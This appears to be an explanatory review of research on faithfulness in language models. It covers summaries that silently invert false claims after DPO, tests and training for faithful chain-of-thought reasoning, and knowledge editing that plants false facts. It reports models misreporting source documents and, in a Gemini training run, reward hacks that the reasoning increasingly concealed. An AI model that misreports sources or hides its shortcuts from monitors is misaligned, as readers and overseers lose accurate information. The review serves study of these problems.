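The pairs isolate truth best for facts like the sleeping position. Nearly three quarters of the safety pairs are about social groups, and the two versions in those pairs differ in offensiveness as well as truth. For example, one opposing document calls the members of a religion criminal, while its confirming version says that people of all religions vary widely.

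### Eight ways to summarise one claim

Suppose a document says a large international study confirmed that drinking seawater daily cures high blood pressure. Zahraei and colleagues sort the possible summaries into eight types.

| Type | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A large study confirmed that drinking seawater every day cures high blood pressure. | Yes |
| Open disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical evidence.]" | Yes |
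| Hedging | A study claims that drinking seawater cures high blood pressure. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely claims that drinking seawater cures high blood pressure. | No |
| Added correction | A study confirmed that seawater cures high blood pressure. However, salt raises it. | No |
| Reframing | This appears to be a satire of medical research. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document because its advice is dangerous. | No |
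| Silent inversion | A large study found no evidence that drinking seawater cures high blood pressure. | No |

Silent inversion is the worst of these for readers because it leaves them believing the document says the opposite of what it actually says. The other unfaithful summaries usually show some sign of the model's doubts, but all six types count equally toward the gap.

The classification is also strict. It accepts an open disclaimer but not an added correction, although the reader learns much the same from both. It even counts "according to the document" as hedging, though many editors would consider the phrase good practice.

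Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, assigned the labels. In a sample of 100 summaries, it always agreed with the majority of five human annotators on whether each summary was faithful. But one model wrote all 100, so the check is weaker evidence of how well Qwen judges summaries from the other models.

### The gap grows most at the DPO stage

Zahraei and colleagues could compare checkpoints from successive training stages for four models. The final stage in the table is online reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The gaps are in percentage points.

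| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four, and the final stage changed it little. On the contested questions, all 22 checkpoints had gaps within five points of zero, which suggests that a model overrides a document only when it has a firm belief.

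The change was largest on safety topics. Tulu-3 70B reported 90.9% of the opposing safety documents faithfully after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

In Zahraei and colleagues' figures, DPO made silent inversion much more frequent. But silent inversion was already the most common error in the SFT version of this model, which hardly ever hedged on these documents. The figures therefore don't quite support the paper's conclusion that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible.

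The 46.9% figure also depends on the system prompt, which was just "You are a helpful assistant" and didn't mention faithfulness. Without that line, silent inversions, which mislead readers without warning, fell to 27.2%, and summaries with an editorial label such as "falsely" rose from about 7% to 17.4%. The model's overall gap changed little, from 31.2 to 27.9 points.

### Larger models and written reasoning

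In all five open model families, the larger model had the larger gap at the end of training. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion version, and 14.3 for the 8-billion Aya Expanse and 21.1 for the 32-billion version. Zahraei and colleagues call this a reverse scaling law. They suggest it occurs because larger models encode stronger beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have had more training against harmful claims.

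Two sizes per family is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the differences between families are as large as those within them. DeepSeek-V3, much larger than any of the open models above, had a gap of 15.8 points, smaller than Tulu-3 8B's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. On opposing safety documents, it refused 46.6% of the time but silently inverted the claim only 1.3% of the time. Among safety topics, it faithfully reported 87.5% of the false claims about health and science but only 25.2% of those about social groups. Someone using it to summarise dubious medical papers would therefore get faithful summaries much more often than the gap suggests.

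Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. This widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, most of all in Llama-3.1-70B, where the gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But it narrowed the gap in all four Tulu-3 checkpoints trained with DPO. In the DPO checkpoint of Tulu-3 70B, the step-by-step prompt reduced silent inversions on safety topics from 46.9% to 22.3%.

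Claude became much less faithful to both kinds of document. It faithfully reported 10.3% of opposing documents, down from 66.7%, and 42.4% of confirming ones, down from 99.0%. It had begun to describe even accurate documents as parodies or thought experiments. Its gap stayed almost the same, at 32.1 points, because the gap measures only the difference between the two rates, and both fell by a similar amount.

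Reading the reasoning wouldn't reliably reveal an altered claim either. In GPT-4o's unfaithful reasoning, the most common pattern was to discuss the document's structure or methods and never mention the change. (Whether written reasoning can be trusted in general is a separate problem.)

### Real posts produce milder changes

The templates are deliberately artificial. They present every claim, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs, as the confirmed finding of a large study so that a model can't reject it for looking unreliable. Few documents that people need summarised state such claims with that much authority.

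Zahraei and colleagues therefore tested seven models on 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of each model's summaries were unfaithful. Most of these hedged, and silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Asking for reasoning first lowered the unfaithfulness rate for every model, from 40.9% to 30.5% on average, whereas on the templates it usually raised the rate.

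These posts were not paired with accurate ones, so we can't tell how much of the hedging was a reaction to false claims. A model might well write "the author claims" when summarising any anonymous health post. The rates could therefore equally overestimate the problem, though Zahraei and colleagues describe them as a lower bound.

The study does not include the leading models of late 2026. Zahraei and colleagues did try GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in one set of experiments but got no usable output.

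### How much does safety data explain?

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the people or models labelling preference pairs may reject a faithful summary of a dangerous document if they want harmless answers. Training on those pairs would teach a model to misreport a harmful claim rather than pass it on.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Tulu-3 data twice, once in full and once without the examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise avoided harm. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. Removing the safety examples cut the model's score on safety tests after DPO from 80.1 to 48.4, so the filter worked. The gaps are again in points.

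| Training | Safety topics | Mathematics and facts | Contested questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Overall, the gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. It fell by 7.5 points on safety topics, but a rise on mathematics and facts partly offset this.

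Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. I think the table supports a weaker claim, that safety data made the problem worse but something else in the training accounts for most of it. About four fifths of the gap on those topics remained after the safety data was removed, and DPO without safety data still raised the gap from 14.9 to 32.9 points.

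One possible cause is a general preference for true statements. Zahraei and colleagues examined this indirectly by writing one faithful and one unfaithful response to each opposing document and scoring both with the Tulu-3 reward model. It scored the faithful response higher 97.4% of the time on contested questions and 78.6% of the time on safety topics, so it doesn't reward misreporting in general.

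But when documents misstated neutral facts, for example by claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth, the model preferred the faithful response in only 23.1% of pairs. That claim is harmless, so a bias against false statements explains the result better than a bias against dangerous ones. On health misinformation, the model preferred the faithful response in exactly half of the pairs.

The pattern isn't consistent, because the reward model strongly preferred faithful reports of false mathematics. The result also depends on how the responses were written. When Zahraei and colleagues compared summaries that models had actually produced, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful ones on safety topics, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They think this is because the unfaithful ones were fluent and well organised.

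Making a model more truthful can make it less faithful to its source, even without preference training. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that adjust a model's internal activity or its choice of words as it writes, without changing its weights. One of these, TruthX, raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%. But it lowered the model's accuracy from 81.3% to 32.7% when the prompt supplied altered facts and asked the model to reason from them.

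### Is DPO itself to blame?

SFT, which comes before DPO, also contributes to the total gap, although the stage table makes DPO look like the main cause. In the controlled run, the gap was already 9.7 points after SFT, about 44% of the 21.8 points it reached after DPO. Zahraei and colleagues put SFT's share at 40–45%, but it varies a lot between models. In the released Tulu-3 checkpoints, the gap after SFT was about a quarter of the gap after DPO for the 8B model and an eighth for the 70B. None of these calculations subtracts any gap the pretrained model had, because the study reports gaps only from SFT onwards.

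They did include a pretrained model in a different test. They had the final version of OLMo-3 7B write 128 summaries of each document, then measured the probability each earlier version assigned to those summaries. All versions favoured faithful summaries on average. On safety topics, the preference was weaker at the end of training than in the pretrained model, with a clear dip at DPO.

Earlier work suggests that SFT alone can also make a model less faithful to its source. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that a model's reliance on the supplied text first rises during instruction fine-tuning, then falls. They note that the decline starts early while scores on standard benchmarks keep improving, so a developer watching only those scores would miss it.

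The mix of training examples may explain part of this. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuned models became worse at extracting information from text the user supplied. Their 2024 version reports that few examples in three common instruction datasets require the model to use such text, which could teach it to give such text less weight. Marking the examples that do require it improved performance on tasks that depend on a document. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained with supplied text came to rely more on that text and less on memory.

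Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of the preferences it learns. Training with another algorithm on the same preference pairs might produce the same gap. Testing this would require training copies of one model on identical data with different algorithms, which they leave to future work.

Alignment training doesn't reduce every kind of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that OLMo-3's explanations of its own behaviour became more faithful over the same stages.

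### Prompts help most models

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to report only what the document states, without adding "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". When Zahraei and colleagues tried this on 15 checkpoints, the median improvement on opposing documents was 8.8 points, and GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1%, but only five of the 15 ended above 93%.

The paper counts five checkpoints as harmed, but one didn't change and another lost only 0.3 points, so the instruction noticeably harmed three. Gemma-3 12B lost the most, 6.6 points overall. Without the instruction, its summaries of claims about social groups often reported the claim and added an explicit disclaimer. The instruction banned disclaimers, and the share of faithful summaries on this topic fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A better instruction would ask for the claim as written and allow a separate note.

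Even with the instruction, some answers still reversed the source's claim without saying so. For example, when given a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o reported that a study had found evidence refuting the claim.

Changing the task can work better than a warning. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for the study's main conclusion in the document's own language, the gap for Tulu-3 70B after DPO was 2.5 points, compared with 31.2 for summaries. Llama-3.1-70B's gap was also 2.5 points. But Claude Sonnet's gap rose to 45.4, so changing the task doesn't help every model.

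### Rebuilding the preference pairs

If preference pairs taught the model to misreport documents, different pairs might teach it to report them faithfully. Zahraei and colleagues started again from the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer summarized an opposing document faithfully and the rejected answer summarized it unfaithfully.

| Tulu-3 8B, no system prompt | Confirming | Opposing | Gap |
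|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| After original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| After DPO on the rebuilt pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

The rebuilt pairs halved the gap compared with the original DPO. On safety topics, faithful reporting of opposing documents rose from 55.2% to 85.0%.

But the SFT version had a smaller gap than either, at 6.3 points, so leaving out the original DPO stage would have reduced the gap more than retraining with faithful pairs did. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't have to produce a gap as large as 21.6 points. It doesn't show that faithful pairs can repair such a gap, because the retrained model started from the SFT version and never saw the original preference pairs. It also doesn't show that faithful pairs would work when mixed with the data that makes a model helpful and safe.

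Zahraei and colleagues note that they also didn't test whether the retraining reduced ability or safety. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) describes an older experiment that gives some reason for concern. Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The drop was still considerable among answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain it.

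A third approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes, rather than its training. Zahraei and colleagues found that activity in Gemma-3 27B differed consistently between opposing and confirming documents. Pushing the activity along a related direction raised the share of faithful answers from 76.0% to 93.0% on 100 test cases. The effect collapsed at about twice the best strength, so the strength needs careful adjustment.

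Some independent evidence suggests that the ability to follow a document survives alignment training. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. In both versions, largely the same attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, determined whether the model answered from the text or from memory, but tuning had changed how strongly they acted.

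### When is it right to depart from the source?

As with ConFiQA's false passages, the right answer depends on whether the user wants the truth or a report of what the document says. Zahraei and colleagues apply their standard only to requests for a report. If a user asks "Should I drink bleach?", a model should contradict any document that recommends it.

People sometimes need to know what a source says even when it is false. A moderator who uses a model to screen health posts needs to know which ones recommend drinking seawater. If a model trained to avoid spreading misinformation summarizes one of these posts as finding no evidence for seawater cures, the moderator will probably leave it up, and more people will see the false advice.

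The model may also be wrong, since a new study might overturn something it learned. If the model silently inverted the study's claim, the reader would miss the new finding and have no reason to check. An open disclaimer avoids this by giving the reader both the document's claim and the model's objection, so it counts as faithful. A refusal is less useful, but it at least sends the reader back to the document.

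Some scepticism is reasonable when a source offers no support for its claim. Pandere and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced how often Llama-3.2-3B accepted a false fact stated in a single sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, from 67.5% to 26.3%. With a longer passage, such as one describing Messi's basketball career, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 95.4%. They consider rejecting the single sentence the calibrated response, which is sensible if the user wants to know which sport Messi plays.

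## Can training make a model's written reasoning match how it reached its answer?

Written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer, as GPT-4o's often did when the model misreported documents. Preference training could in principle help here too, by rewarding faithful reasoning. But researchers have no record of how a network with billions of weights reached an answer, so they can't check its reasoning the way a fact-checker checks a biography against Wikipedia. Instead, they change something and see whether the answer changes too.

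### Altering the text or removing the knowledge

Suppose a user asks a model who the head of state of Bobby Moore's country is. The model writes that Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom and that its head of state is Charles III, then answers "Charles III".

One kind of test alters the written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four versions:

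- Early answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer immediately.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step, such as making Moore an American citizen, and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part of the reasoning and lets the model write the rest.

If a model relied on its written reasoning, cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it or replacing it with filler text should change the answer, and paraphrasing it shouldn't. If nothing changes the answer, the model may have settled on it first and written the reasoning as a justification. Using these tests, Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones, and that reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems. A model that can add two numbers without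 writing anything down may not need the steps, which could explain these results.

The other kind of test removes knowledge from the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step, such as Moore's citizenship, and then check whether its answer changes.

Altering a step in the reasoning and erasing a fact from the model's memory can give different results for the same reasoning. A model that knows Moore well might ignore a false step about American citizenship and still answer "Charles III", which counts as unfaithful. But erasing the fact could change the answer, because the model was using the fact from memory, not from its written reasoning. If the model instead took the step from a document in the prompt, altering the step could change the answer, but there might be no stored fact to erase.

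Erasing knowledge also tests only what the model wrote down, so it misses any influence missing from the written reasoning. Young tested for such omissions directly by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, though the results depend on how researchers decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint.

### Early attempts gained little

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried three ways to make reasoning more faithful. They put examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt, fine-tuned models on such examples, and adjusted the models' internal activity during generation. To score faithfulness, they gave the model its steps back one at a time and tracked the probability of its final answer. Reasoning scored higher if the model needed most of the steps to reach that answer.

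Examples in the prompt usually raised the score but often lowered accuracy. Adjusting internal activity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct made no significant difference, and the best settings varied between datasets.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, training GPT-3.5 on its most faithful reasoning raised its faithfulness score from 0.40 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 47% to 43%. Training it on its own reasoning without selecting for faithfulness gave a score of 0.49, so the selection added very little. On algebra problems, the score barely changed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning made the reasoning more faithful but cut accuracy by about 20%.

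A low score on the early answering test doesn't always mean the reasoning is faulty. GPT-4 answered TruthfulQA equally well with and without written reasoning. When a model doesn't need its reasoning to answer, the reasoning is rated unfaithful even if it accurately describes why the answer is right.

### DPO on the most and least faithful reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and scored them with one of the tests. They paired the highest-scoring chain, as the preferred response, with the lowest-scoring one, as the rejected response. They trained models either with SFT on the preferred chains or with DPO on the pairs, and measured whether scores on the other tests also improved.

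Sun and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with questions from LogiQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Besides the four text-altering tests and the erasure test, they used CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the reasoning. It then checks whether the two sets of estimates match. CC-SHAP was too slow to use in training.

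| Test used for training | Test used for evaluation | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the text | Erasing knowledge | 40 of 48 |
| Erasing knowledge | Altering the text or CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Erasing knowledge | Altering the text or CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| Altering the text | A different alteration, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| Altering the text | A different alteration, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

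Training on one kind of test usually improved the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that erasing knowledge is the more reliable training target, but the counts hardly support this. Training on it improved the other kind of test in 47 of 55 cases, or 85%, compared with 83% in the other direction. The 55 cases also exclude the SFT version of Llama on LogiQA. If all five of its results had been failures, the rate would have been 78%.

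The gains were also small. On OpenBookQA, training directly on the erasure test raised the score on that test by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on filler tokens achieved about 83% of that gain. On LogiQA, training on early answering achieved only 23% of the gain from direct training. Across all the tests, DPO raised scores by 0.020 on average and SFT by 0.013.

Training that improves a model's result on one test can worsen its result on another. Training models to change their answers after a mistake was added to their reasoning made them do worse on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases. A model trained this way can become more sensitive to any change in its reasoning, including harmless rewording that should not affect its answer. The conflict was clearer when the weight changes from two trained versions of Llama were combined. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 in the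 untrained model to 0.38 in the best combination, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

Training mostly preserved accuracy. On OpenBookQA it improved in every case, by an average of 7.8% after SFT and 6.3% after DPO. On LogiQA it improved in 17 of 30 cases, and the average change was close to zero.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a good strategy to improve health. Before training, it correctly chose a spa trip but wrote that a spa's main benefits might not amount to better general health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which is good for health according to the question. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but it is harder to say whether it better explains why the model chose the spa. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tests are only proxies for faithfulness.

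### Training a model to follow an edited step

A teacher who corrects an entry in a model's marking checklist expects the grade to change too. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting a model's written reasoning changes its answer, using tasks where a fixed rule turns the written step into the answer.

Suppose a chemistry rubric gives 2 points for naming a reaction and 3 for balancing the equation. The model marks both as done and gives 5 points, which is consistent with its checklist. The researchers then change the second item to not done and ask for the grade again. The grade should now be 2, but a model that is grading from the student's text instead of the checklist may repeat 5.

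Their stricter measure counts a case only if the model's answer matched its own step before the edit and the edited step afterwards. Across 12 open models, scores on this measure averaged about 18 to 23 points lower than consistency before the edit on three of the four tasks. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which is the opposite of what the teacher needs.

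Somov and colleagues then trained two models with DPO. As in Context-DPO, the rejected answer was a "stubborn" one, which here meant that it kept the original decision. The chosen answer followed the edited step. They compared the training with prompts that told the model to prioritize the step. The strongest prompt called the step the ultimate truth.

The table gives three percentages for Qwen-3 8B: accuracy, consistency with its own step, and consistency both before and after the edit.

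| Task | Standard prompt | Strongest prompt | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 30 / 63 / 52 | 34 / 74 / 63 | 30 / 86 / 73 |
| Checking claims | 63 / 72 / 31 | 39 / 44 / 21 | 92 / 93 / 29 |
| Checking statements against tables | 46 / 28 / 19 | 42 / 30 / 19 | 79 / 33 / 26 |
| Predicting a program's output | 46 / 55 / 30 | 48 / 54 / 30 | 59 / 60 / 37 |

DPO didn't lower accuracy on any task, while the strongest prompt lowered it on two, including claim checking, where accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. DPO also raised the strict measure on every task except claim checking, where that measure fell from 31% to 29% even though accuracy rose to 92%.

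Much of the improvement came from the model becoming more consistent before any edit. On the chemistry task, 83% of initially consistent answers also followed the edit before DPO (52 of 63), compared with 85% after DPO (73 of 86), so training hardly changed how the model responded to edits. On the claim-checking task, this share fell from 43% to 31%. It rose clearly only on the last two tasks, from 68% to 79% and from 55% to 62%.

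A simpler remedy was to have the model pass the step to an external program that works out the answer. This nearly closed the gap in most cases, because the model only had to copy the step correctly. That may be enough for a teacher who wants corrections to affect the answer, but it doesn't make the model's own reasoning more faithful. Similarly, the fact that a model follows an edited checklist doesn't explain why it filled in the original one as it did.

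### Checking the tests with knowledge edits

All these results depend on the tests used to measure faithfulness. To check whether a test can recognise faithful reasoning, researchers need examples where they already know the model's reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used knowledge editing to create such examples in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

Zaman and Srivastava make two versions of a model, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test of faithfulness, applied to the first version, should score the Berlin explanation above the London one. They report how often this happens, and choosing at random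 would be right 50% of the time.

In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Single facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75 / 42 | 50 / 30 | 47 / 29 | 49 / 47 |
| Filler tokens | 82 / 28 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 27 | 52 / 47 |
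| Adding mistakes | 49 / 41 | 58 / 60 | 58 / 42 | 44 / 55 |
| Paraphrasing | 56 / 56 | 56 / 51 | 61 / 58 | 51 / 54 |
| CC-SHAP | 56 / 60 | 32 / 94 | 54 / 51 | 49 / 54 |

No test did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, which are the closest to the reasoning that developers want to check. The paraphrasing test was the most dependable, scoring significantly above chance in five of the eight columns of results, but never by much. The filler-token test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually picked the unfaithful one.

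The method only works if the edits do. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the edited model found the supposedly faithful explanation less surprising than the other. It nearly always did for single facts, but less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy results say little about the tests. (An edited model can also return to the old fact while it reasons.)

They repeated the experiment with MEMIT, a method that edits the weights. Because the two sets of results were strongly correlated, they concluded that the choice of editing method made no significant difference. But the filler-token score fell from 82% to 46% on single facts with Qwen, and all five tests in the table scored below 50%. Much of the correlation probably comes from two other tests, for explanations written after the answer, which scored near zero with either method.

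Those scores are near zero because a test that gives only a yes or no will often give the same result for both explanations, and a tie counts as a failure. Versions that measured the change in the answer's probability scored much higher, and Sun and colleagues used these in their training. Even so, a gain of 0.02 on tests this unreliable is weak evidence that a model's reasoning has become more faithful.

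### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacks) to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking-associated features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

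If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking vocabulary therefore probably overstates how much open discussion declined, and it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a sign of better behaviour.

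This small run didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Sun and colleagues' training is less direct because it scores reasoning by its effect on the answer rather than by what the model admits, but they didn't test whether their models became more or less open about shortcuts.

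## How does knowledge editing change a fact inside a model?

Knowledge editing targets a single fact, whereas preference training shifts a model's answers to thousands of questions at once. An edit starts from a triple, such as (Space Needle, city, Paris), and is meant to make the model answer Paris instead of Seattle, the answer it learned. Researchers often test editing with false facts like this one because the unedited model gives them a low probability, so if the answer changes, the edit must have changed it.

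### What a good edit changes

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the requirements for a successful edit with one that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The model should say "baseball" both when it gets the edited sentence and when the question is reworded, as in "What sport does he play professionally?" It should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. It should also keep writing normal prose instead of repeating "baseball baseball baseball".

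The change should also carry over to whatever follows from it, which researchers call portability. *Learning to Edit* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. Afterwards, the model should name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife, but its answer about who is chancellor shouldn't change.

These requirements are in tension. An edit has to carry over to rewordings and consequences of the new fact without also changing facts about other people, such as changing Kobe Bryant's sport to baseball.

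### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, and the output of each is added to the hidden state. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

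*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that a feed-forward layer does almost the same calculation as a lookup in a memory of keys and values. The hidden layer's width is the number of key-value pairs. The paper conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern.

The best-known editing methods use a coarser version of this idea, as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, explain. They treat the whole list of numbers between the two matrices as one key, k, and the second matrix, W, as the store that turns it into a value, v:

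v = W k

When the model reads the end of "Space Needle", the key k would stand for the tower and the value v would contain what the layer has stored about it. Editing the fact means changing W so that this key produces a different value. This is difficult because the same numbers in W also produce the values for every other key.

### Choosing the layer and token by causal tracing

A large model has dozens of layers, so an editor needs some way to choose where to make the change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing for this. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

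1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and they record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one hidden state, for one token at one layer, back to its clean value.

The importance of that state, its indirect effect, is

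effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for one Space Needle prompt. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.401, the effect of that state would be the increase, 0.4.

Meng, Bau and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States just before the answer also mattered, as expected.

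They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the information to where the answer will appear. An editor can therefore target a middle layer at that token.

### Is the fact really stored there?

Later evidence only loosely supports this picture. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, which the standard methods edit, but edits within those layers still worked.

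At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

The correlation may be weak partly because edits at most layers worked almost completely. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similarly weak correlations with other measures, models and editing methods. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, so that tracing did help to predict success, the choice of layer predicted it far better.

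The layer a trace identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings.

One explanation is that no single layer holds the fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They then looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German" when only those layers processed her name. At the other layers, they substituted hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the other layers to process her name.

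For most facts, the model needed several layers to produce the answer, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers could also produce the same answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step the model needs, which need not be where the fact is stored.

*Moir* (2026) found that factual recall was most concentrated in Qwen3-8B, mainly in layers 8 to 17, and most spread out in OLMo2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

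An edited fact may not behave like a learned one inside the model. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, signs of "South Africa" first appeared among the model's top candidates at layer 39. Afterward, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. This is a single case, but it suggests the edit added a new route to an answer rather than replacing the old fact in place.

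A successful edit at one layer shows that editing that layer can change the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the old fact. Developers can still choose a good layer to edit by trying several and measuring the results.

### How ROME computes the change

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, makes a single change to W at one layer. It has three steps.

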